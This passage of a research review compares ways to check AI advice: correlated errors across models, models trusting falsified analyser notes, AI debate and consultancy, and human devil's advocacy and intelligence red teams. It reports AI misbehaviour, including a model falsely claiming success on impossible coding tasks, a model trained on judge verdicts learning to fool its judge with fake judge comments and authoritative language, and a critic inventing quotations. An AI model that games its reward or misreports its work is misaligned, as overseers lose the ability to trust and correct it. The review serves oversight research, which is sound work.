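|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 860 |
| One right, one wrong | 180 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98.8% | 93.5% |

If the two models' errors were independent, the second model would disagree with the first on 90 of the first's 100 mistakes, but with correlated errors it disagrees on 40. In the correlated case, agreement between the models raises the user's confidence from 90% to only about 93%.

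If two models give different wrong answers to a question, the disagreement at least warns the user, but there is no such warning when they give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

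The invented 60% above is how often the second model is wrong when the first is, while Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong. If both rates applied, the models would agree on 36 of the 60 shared failures and disagree on the other 24.

Models from the same developer shared more of their wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A user who moves from two mediocre models to two excellent ones will see fewer errors, but the excellent models may share a larger proportion of the errors they still make.

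Consulting more models doesn't necessarily expose errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not reliably select the right answer.

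### Measuring how alike two models are

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because two good models agree mainly by being right. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions if their errors were independent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The models with correlated errors in the table agree on 92%, so their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. This measure is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical patterns of error.

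Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice. They found that model judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. They also found, among more than 100 models with downloadable weights, that similarity between models from different developers had risen with capability.

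A lower correlation doesn't guarantee many fewer shared errors, because the checker's accuracy matters too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. Both then accept 9.8% of them. A checker from another family that lowers ρ to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%. A checker that leaves ρ at 0.36 but accepts only 10% of false claims brings it down to 6.3%.

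Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 models, using simple classifiers that read true-or-false judgements from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly. This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' result, but the tasks were different. Gorbett's models judged fixed claims that none of them had written, so a checker never had to judge an argument in its own style. It makes sense for a user to look for accurate checkers first, then choose one of them from a different developer.

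Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues separately gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A manager could ask two chatbots, in separate conversations, whether the cheaper of two pumps costs less over five years than the other, then whether it costs at least as much. Contradictory answers would expose a problem, but consistent ones would prove little, because both models may have the comparison backwards.

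### Models that accept a tool's assurances

A checker often receives the results of earlier checks. If it takes them on trust, a mistake can pass through several reviews. Liu and Gao studied this with models that looked for security flaws in computer code. They gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it, and falsified some of the notes. Some of the falsified notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing.

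The study covered 11 model set-ups from four developers and 16,572 audits. False assurances cut one DeepSeek model's detection of real flaws from 75% to 64%, and detection fell by 19 percentage points in two other models. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

The DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each note against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances, almost the same share as for false alarms. The model could usually recognize a false assurance, but often didn't check.

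Instructions did not reliably fix this. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% in the first trial, but only from 38% to 45% on new code, which could have been chance. Having the model verify the notes in a separate step, then showing it which ones the code contradicted, worked better. In a test on 300 new pairs of flawed and repaired functions, this raised detection from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that could also have been chance. Each model acted as its own verifier, so the benefit came from giving it a separate task and the code to compare against.

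Liu and Gao also had the model commit to a verdict before it saw the notes, much like the doctors who make their own diagnosis first. This helped it use true notes but did little to protect it from false assurances.

Hospital purchasing is very different from code auditing, but the same thing could happen when a manager pastes a recommendation into a second chatbot. If the recommendation says that the pump's alarm "meets the safety standard", the second chatbot may examine the price instead of checking that claim. The manager would do better to give it that sentence and the relevant pages of the manual, and ask only whether they match.

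Asking a model how much it trusts other machines is unlikely to reveal this problem. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight models from 2024, all of which rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. The models then saw ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm. One source was right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and the algorithm was the better source in half the cases. The models bet on the algorithm more often than on the expert, and did so about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance.

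### Checks that do not depend on a model's opinion

Some checks don't depend on any model's judgment of the answer. If a chatbot writes a program that converts prescriptions into pump settings, a pharmacist can run it on cases worked out by hand. For 500 millilitres over four hours, it should give 125 millilitres an hour. The pharmacist has to supply the expected results, because the chatbot's may contain the same mistakes as the program.

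Proof checkers such as Lean accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so a persuasive but faulty argument fails. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. A valid proof that a staff rota always leaves a nurse on every ward is of little use if the formal statement left out night shifts.

Lu and colleagues found that models were much more useful for checking logic and maths than for checking facts. A completed Sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve, but checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as answering the question. A second model therefore tends to help least with facts, and the simplest way to check those is to open the source, which is often quick.

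The user also has to see the result of the check, such as a test log or a page of the manual. A chatbot's statement that it ran the tests or read the manual is another self-endorsement, and Bowkis and colleagues' examples included a model that falsely reported success on impossible coding tasks. But no program can test whether merging two hospital wards will work, so these checks cover only parts of such advice, such as its arithmetic, its citations and its predictions once the results are in.

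### Giving every checker the same mistakes

Most of these studies used planted errors, exam questions or outdated models, and few compared all the checks on the same material. A better study would collect practical advice from a current model, determine without those checks which pieces were wrong, and then run each check on every piece. It would report the rates at which each check accepted good advice and bad advice.

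Because every checker would see the same mistakes, the study could be fairly small. If two checkers reach different verdicts on 30% of the mistakes, about 230 mistakes are enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in the share they catch. An adviser that is wrong one time in ten would have to answer about 2,300 questions to produce that many.

The study would also need equally accurate checkers from the adviser's developer and from other developers. If the outside models caught clearly more of the adviser's mistakes, users would have a reason to prefer a checker from a different developer, even at equal accuracy. If they caught about the same number, users should choose the most accurate checker, whoever made it. The mistakes that every model accepted would show how much checking remains for people, tests and sources.

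## Does debate help a weaker judge more than a single adviser does?

A second AI can argue with the adviser in front of the person who has to decide. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often that person, or a weaker model standing in for them, reaches the right answer. In these experiments, debate usually beats consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer, but the usual setup assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Debate's advantage is much less consistent over an adviser that chooses its own answer, as real advisers do.

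### Judges who have not read the story

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the experts had read a short story and the judge had not, so the judge lacked information rather than ability. With human experts, judges picked the right answer from two options 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When the experts were more skilled, judges were more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. Zhang and colleagues note that many errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent in a debate could have quoted that evidence.

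*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of reading task with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 60% without any help. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% without it, according to Quanta Magazine.

Much of this gain may have come from the quotations. As Kenton and colleagues point out, Khan's judges did better with the verified quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and extra rounds of debate didn't help. A hospital manager who lacks a document may therefore gain more from seeing the right page than from hearing two AIs argue about it.

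Khan and colleagues also made their AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. This helped judges in debates but hurt them in consultancies. The reason is clear from how a consultancy is scored when the consultant has the right answer half the time:

accuracy = ½ × (chance of convincing the judge when right) + ½ × (1 − chance of convincing the judge when wrong)

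Suppose a consultant is right half the time, and convinces the judge 80% of the time when right and 50% when wrong. The judge's accuracy is 65%. If a more persuasive consultant convinces the judge 95% of the time when right and 85% when wrong, accuracy falls to 55%, because persuasiveness improved more on the wrong answers, where it had more room to improve. Roger notes in *Open consultancy* that the gap between these two rates narrowed in Khan's data as the selection of arguments became more demanding. In a debate, the debater arguing against the wrong answer also becomes more persuasive.

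A judge with no firm opinion has little protection against a persuasive adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI models argued with people about factual claims. People with low confidence found true and false claims equally persuasive. The models were less successful at arguing for a falsehood when the person was already confident of the truth, but people asking for advice are seldom in that position. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of people's initial answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

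### The dispute over the baseline

A judge who always agrees with a standard consultant will be right 50% of the time. If an ordinary adviser is right 84% of the time, a judge who always agrees with it will be too. Beating a standard consultant is therefore a fairly easy test, and Roger argued that researchers should compare debate with open consultancy instead. He gave a 70% chance that open consultancy, with suitable training, would beat debate on the reading task.

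Researchers use the standard design because it represents a bad case, in which the people who train an AI can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and because it supplies plenty of wrong advice to study. A reply to Roger's post adds that judges may stop paying attention once an adviser is usually right. Experimenters who then concentrated on the adviser's mistakes would move back towards an even split between right and wrong advice. Khan accepted open consultancy as the better baseline for research on controlling AIs that may be scheming, but not for cases where the main difficulty is the judge's lack of expertise.

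The choice of baseline can reverse the result. In general,

accuracy = *p* × (share of right advice accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

where *p* is how often the adviser is right. Suppose, with fictitious figures, that a judge who hears only the adviser accepts 95% of its right advice and rejects 15% of its wrong advice. With an opponent present, the judge accepts 85% and rejects 45%.

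| Adviser is right | Accuracy with the adviser alone | Accuracy with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 55% | 65% |
| 75% of the time | 75% | 75% |
| 84% of the time | 82% | 79% |

The judge reacts to each kind of advice in the same way in all three rows. Only the adviser's reliability changes, and when it is above 75%, adding an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy.

Accuracy may still be the wrong measure. Out of 100 recommendations from the adviser that is right 84% of the time, adding the opponent reduces the bad ones accepted from about 14 to 9 but raises the good ones rejected from about 4 to 13. That would be a good trade when approving drug pumps, but not when choosing office chairs.

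### Nine tasks and an adviser that chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued before four model judges, three of them weaker, on nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included maths, logic and science questions, the debaters and the judge had the same information.

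Debate beat standard consultancy across these tasks, but it didn't always beat letting the judge answer alone. When judges couldn't see the article, debate helped most of them, though they did best when they could read it themselves. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

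When the consultant could choose its answer, it chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the text questions without an article and 71% of the questions with images. The consultant was about equally likely to convince the judge whether its choice was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting wrong choices and somewhat worse at accepting right ones, much as in the fictitious example. Overall accuracy was lower with debate than with open consultancy on the reading tasks. On the other tasks, it was about the same for the strongest judge and lower for the weaker ones.

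Commenting on the study, Roger was not surprised that open consultancy did badly when the adviser was mistaken. He described open consultancy as a way to find out what a model believes, not to catch its mistakes. That makes it useful against an AI that knows the answer and might lie, but much less useful to a manager whose chatbot has misread a specification.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates in which their strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. In six of the 12 general-knowledge debates, the dishonest debater had exploited an ambiguous question. A better honest debater would not have prevented most of these errors.

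The study used no human judges, and nobody had trained the AIs to debate.

### When the adviser is much stronger than the judge

Even if debate works today, it may stop working as advisers improve faster than the people judging them. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between an overseer and the AI it oversees. They used four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a search for hidden flaws in code, and a simulated conflict in which the overseer had to spot bad advice.

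Engels and colleagues measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points out of eleven. They estimated that at a 400-point gap, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other games. Elasky and colleagues summarise the results as showing that success declined in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

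Debate was therefore the most robust of the four, but it still failed nearly half the time at that gap. The overseers were models, and the ratings measure performance in particular games, so a manager can't use them to estimate how far a chatbot is ahead of the hospital's purchasing committee.

### Adding one critic to an adviser that chooses its answer

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a direct comparison of debate and open consultancy to find out whether debate could produce better reward labels, the right-or-wrong verdicts that developers use to train a model. One AI wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree. The judge, a weaker model, saw the problem, the solution and all the arguments.

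The study used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles, and scored judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "right" or "wrong", F1 combines how often the judge is correct when giving that verdict with how many of the answers that deserve it receive it. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores. If 80 of 100 answers are right and a judge approves them all, its accuracy is 80% but its macro-F1 is 44%.

| Adviser and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in macro-F1 points | Judge did its own checking: without critic → with critic |
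|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers correct verdicts. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, which is probably the safer estimate. The last two changes could easily be due to chance.

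In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the disagreement instead of working through the problem. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues cannot tell which condition matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models.

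Where the critic helped, judges' rate of approving bad solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected hardly any more good ones. This is a better trade-off than in Kenton's experiment, perhaps because Elasky's critic didn't have to attack solutions it thought were right. On the programming problems, a second independent consultant did not help judges as much as the critic did.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the successful pairs, judges who also saw the later rebuttals reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. For someone using a chatbot, one good critique could be enough.

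These are the clearest gains over open consultancy in any of the experiments here. Every judge was a model, and the tasks let judges test a claim against a worked example.

### Advisers that may change their minds

A debater must defend its answer even after hearing a good reason to abandon it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drops that rule. Two models that have reached different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they disagree. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

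Jiang and colleagues tested disagreement resolution on 620 expert-level questions where exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. They used two pairs of advisers, two judges and three sets of questions, making 12 conditions. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12, and the difference was statistically significant in eight of those.

| Source of the final answer | Average accuracy |
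|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after hearing two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better of the two advisers, with no judge | 64.6% |

Debate did badly here. A judge who chose between the two advisers' answers by tossing a coin would have scored 50%, because one adviser was always right. Judges were also more accurate in eight of the 12 conditions when they saw two separate cases instead of a debate. This is a fairer comparison than one with standard consultancy because the two consultants defended answers they had reached themselves, although the judge heard two consultants instead of one.

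Disagreement resolution beat the two independent consultants in nine conditions. But on the hardest questions, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the consultants did better by about 19 percentage points with either judge. GPT-4o switched answers readily in both directions, so the result depended largely on Claude, whose confidence was a poorer guide to correctness on harder questions.

The judge did very little checking. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. The method therefore worked mainly by giving the judge a better answer to accept, which is closer to deference than to supervision. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

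The experiment also left out questions on which both advisers began with the same wrong answer. A manager can't exclude such questions, and two AIs that share an error would have no disagreement to resolve. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are broadly honest, and warn of "agreement traps", in which both settle on a wrong answer.

### Training against a critic

All the results so far come from models that researchers simply told to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues instead trained a model on the judge's verdicts. The model solved maths problems and earned a reward when a weaker judge accepted its solution. This is close to Roger's open consultancy, because the model chose its own answer and gained by being convincing. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which was rewarded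 when the judge rejected the solution.

Without a critic, the model improved at first and then learned to fool the judge. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, these fake comments appeared in almost all its solutions. The model's rewards from the judge kept rising as its accuracy fell.

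The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and stayed near that level, while without one it peaked at 72.6% and later declined. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%. Debate's advantage over something like open consultancy was only about two percentage points at the peak, but it grew as training continued. A developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so avoiding the decline may matter more than the higher peak.

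This partly answers a question Roger raised about Kenton's earlier study. He asked whether an adviser trained to be convincing would learn to argue for what it believes or for whatever is easiest to defend. On these problems, training without a critic rewarded tricks, but the experiment doesn't establish whether the model believed its wrong answers.

The critic could cheat too. With no length limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques that exploited the judge's preference for length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to at most 150 words. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem. Giving the solver a rebuttal helped in that case, although rebuttals added nothing in Elasky's tests without training.

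Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge. Both experiments used maths and an AI judge. A fake verdict may be less likely to fool people than an AI judge, though a long critique may tire them more.

### People and models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) compared human judges with weaker AI judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights or only supported early research. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers didn't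 hide an article from the judges, but most people knew little about the subjects.

Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (*p* = .028). The *p*-value is the chance of a change at least that large if debate made no difference. After a consultancy, which uses a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that was not statistically significant.

The result is encouraging but less decisive than it looks. The two groups started ten percentage points apart. The percentages correspond to 53 right answers from 92 people after debate, and random answers, with a 50% chance of being right, would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The nine-point difference between the groups at the end could also be due to chance. The consultant had to argue for the false statement half the time, and there was no open consultancy group, so there is no figure for the fairer comparison.

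When researchers combined the votes people had cast separately after a debate, group accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy. Individual accuracy was 61% across people who had read debates, including those who later joined a discussion, and 75% among those who were at least 85% confident.

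Model judges had much less room to improve, because they knew most of the answers already.

| Model judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | .068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

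Claude Sonnet 4's fall after debate narrowly misses significance at the usual .05 level. Claude also fell after consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = .041), so debate was not clearly worse for it than a single consultant. Gemma, a small model, fell to near chance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That would explain why people gained more than models in their study, and it fits the earlier reading experiments. But the researchers wrote the statements themselves without having experts verify them, and telling two short statements apart is much simpler than evaluating a plan.

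They also tested panels of model judges, and the results are a reason to be cautious about agreement between AIs. They gave some judges a true belief about the subject and others a false one. When three copies of Claude had to agree after a debate, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of copies that did not have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models. Jiang's advisers were also different models, which may partly explain why they were often right when they agreed.

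### A policy question with no answer key

Suppose a chatbot advises a hospital manager to merge two wards. The manager can give a second AI the recommendation and the hospital's records, and ask for the strongest objection and the page that supports it. This resembles the reading experiments, where debate worked best, because the manager hasn't read all the records but can check a quotation. If the second AI finds that one ward was full on 40 nights last winter, the manager can look up the figure.

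The judges in Elasky's study did not benefit from a critic whose objections they only summarised, and there is no good reason to expect a busy manager to do better. One short critique that the manager checks is therefore likely to help more than five rounds of critique that the manager only reads. Unlike a devil's advocate, the critic should also be free to say that the plan is sound.

Other parts of the experiments apply less well to the manager's decision. The judges knew that one of the available answers was right, whereas the manager's two options, merging the wards or leaving them alone, might both be worse than hiring more nurses. The experiments' questions were also meant to have fixed meanings. "Will the merger improve care?" could refer to infections, waiting times or patients' comfort, and two AIs using different meanings can argue indefinitely. The manager should choose the measure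 before asking for arguments. Even then, no debate can establish how many extra minutes of waiting are worth one fewer infection.

This manager also can't calculate from these studies whether an opponent would improve their decisions overall, because that depends on how often the chatbot is right about mergers, which nobody has measured. In the confirmation-bias study, reading both sides helped people mainly when the chatbot was wrong, so an opponent is easier to justify when a bad merger would do much more harm than a missed opportunity.

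### A test on policies whose results are still sealed

Some policy questions have answers that researchers can check. Governments and charities run randomised trials of job training, school meals and reminders for medical appointments, and the results exist for some time before anyone publishes them. During that time, researchers could ask judges whether each programme met a target its organisers had set in advance, and neither the judges nor the advisers could look up the answer.

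A current model would study the plans for each trial and choose its own answer. The researchers would then randomly assign people with experience of policy work to one of four groups, all with the same amount of time and the same documents:

- Some would work without AI.
- Some would question the adviser.
- Some would question the adviser and also read a critique from another model, which could agree or disagree.
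- Some would read an exchange in which the two models tried to resolve any disagreement.

The researchers would report how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice. To detect a fall from 60% to 45% in how often people accepted wrong advice, they would need about 175 judgements of wrong advice in each group. If the adviser were wrong 30% of the time, each group would need about 580 judgements in total, and more if the same people or trials appeared repeatedly. The researchers should keep the cases in which both models made the same mistake.

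Researchers would also need to repeat the test with models trained to win over human judges, since an adviser that is honest when simply asked to argue may not stay honest after that training. If the critic led people to accept less wrong advice in both versions, without doing equal harm by leading them to reject good advice, debate would be worth using in decisions like the ward merger. If people with only the documents did just as well, the hospital would do better to give its manager an afternoon to read them.

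## Do appointed challengers improve judgement?

Organisations appointed people to argue against their plans long before anyone gave the job to an AI. Laboratory experiments suggest that disagreement often improves a group's work, but helps less when everyone knows the dissenter was assigned to disagree. The best-known structured method in intelligence analysis has done worse in tests. Researchers have hardly tested full red teams, which have their own question and their own access to the evidence.

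### Groups told to disagree

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of MBA students study a company and recommend a strategy using one of three methods. Under devil's advocacy, half of the group drafted a plan and the other half criticised it. Under dialectical inquiry, the other half instead wrote a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. The consensus groups talked until they agreed. Both of the first two methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decision.

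Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, looked for the reason. Groups that used either form of conflict produced better recommendations than their members had produced on average, while consensus groups did not. Conflict therefore seems to help a group use what its members already know. However, beating the average member is a fairly weak test, since a group could usually do so by adopting its second-best member's recommendation.

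Charles Schwenk summarised the research on devil's advocacy in 1990 and found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who did not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). De Dreu and Weingart also warn that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense. It is less clear which form of conflict is best. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a business game, and dialectical inquiry led to better long-term planning than devil's advocacy or consensus.

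A strategy exercise often has no right answer, so researchers have to rate how good the work looks. A rater who likes explicit assumptions will favour a method that produces long lists of them, whether or not the resulting strategy would have made the company more money.

### Role-players and sincere dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that people respond to an assigned dissenter as they do to a real one. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her account of an experiment she and her colleagues published in 2001. Each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others also preferred a low sum. A third person either agreed, sincerely wanted a high sum, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had scripted all the arguments and gave the sincere dissenter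 and the devil's advocate the same ones.

The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, while those who had faced the sincere dissenter were prompted to consider other views. In a second experiment that year, Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers varied whether participants knew what the devil's advocate really believed. The sincere dissenter still led to more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate.

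The arguments were identical, so a more eloquent devil's advocate would not necessarily have closed the gap. People can dismiss an objection more easily when they know the person raising it may not believe it. However, Nemeth and her colleagues measured thoughts and proposed solutions, not whether a group reached the right decision.

An organisation can avoid the problem by choosing people who already disagree. De Dreu and Weingart cite experiments in which teams made better decisions when their members had different preferences before the discussion. If nobody disagrees, someone can at least prepare objections before the meeting instead of improvising them. The Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* describes investors who choose a stock, then spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and must answer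 questions about it. This sounds like a sensible rule for a hospital about to buy 200 pumps, but in the interview it is an example from practice, not an experimental result.

### Testing the matrix

Analysis of competing hypotheses, the matrix method described earlier, has been tested more directly. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use it or not on a problem with known correct probabilities. The analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. Evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and there was some sign that it made judgements less consistent and less accurate.

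Analysts who used the matrix were also less likely to use base rates, meaning how common each possibility is to begin with. Suppose 95% of a pump's alarms come from a blocked line and 5% from a faulty sensor, and a technician finds evidence that is three times as likely with a faulty sensor as with a blocked line. The matrix may now show a cross against the blocked line and none against the sensor, even though the chance of a faulty sensor is only about 14% (odds of 5 × 3 to 95).

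Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, had already reported other results from the same experiment. The analysts using the matrix were slightly less accurate than the others. The researchers cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts. Counting the two papers as separate evidence against the matrix would be circular reporting.

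Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that the method prevented neither confirmation bias nor undue influence from the order in which evidence arrived. Researchers have published only about half a dozen experiments on it, and together they show little or no overall benefit.

Welton Chang and colleagues raised two broader objections in 2018. A technique that reduces overconfidence may make analysts underconfident, and nobody is measuring whether it does. Splitting a problem into small judgements may also add random error. For example, a matrix with five pieces of evidence and three hypotheses needs 15 ratings, and an analyst might give different ones the next day.

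Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 core techniques was more favourable to organised disagreement. He concluded that conflict improves analysis. The matrix emphasises searching for evidence against each hypothesis, but he concluded that weighing the evidence is more useful.

### How little agencies have measured

In 2014, the research organisation RAND interviewed intelligence managers, analysts and methods specialists. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) reported that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how structured techniques affected the quality of analysis. The agencies graded samples of their finished reports, but not on whether the judgements proved right.

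Artner and colleagues found only a few older studies, and their results were mixed. Structured hypothesis testing clearly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments and made little difference in the other. In a 2004 experiment, the matrix reduced confirmation bias only among people with no professional background in intelligence. In some academic studies, a devil's advocate made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

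RAND also ran a small pilot review of finished intelligence reports. The minority that used structured techniques generally covered a wider range of outcomes and implications than the rest. The reviewers could not tell whether the techniques caused the difference, since analysts who choose to use them may be more thorough anyway.

### Team B

Because there are so few experiments, people often argue from famous cases. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, let teams of outsiders examine the same intelligence on Soviet forces as the agency's own analysts. The best-known team, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, assessed Soviet strategic aims. The team acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately chosen members with a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the official one.

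Team B argued that the CIA too readily assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did, and many analysts would accept that criticism today. But many of Team B's own estimates were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. It also found no evidence that Soviet forces had a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, but suggested that they might have deployed one anyway. If finding such a system would have confirmed the team's fears, and not finding one did not reduce them, the search could not have counted against its view.

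A 1989 CIA review found that the official estimates made between 1974 and 1986 had also consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces. The organisers had picked outsiders who were likely to err towards alarm, as the official estimates already did, so the outsiders were unlikely to correct them.

### The Abbottabad estimates

By early 2011 the CIA had followed a courier to a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where it suspected Osama bin Laden was living. Nobody had identified him there. According to published accounts, the officer leading the search was 95% sure, others were about 80% sure, and the CIA's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Officials then asked a small red team at the National Counterterrorism Center to reassess the evidence. The team's lowest estimate was about 40%.

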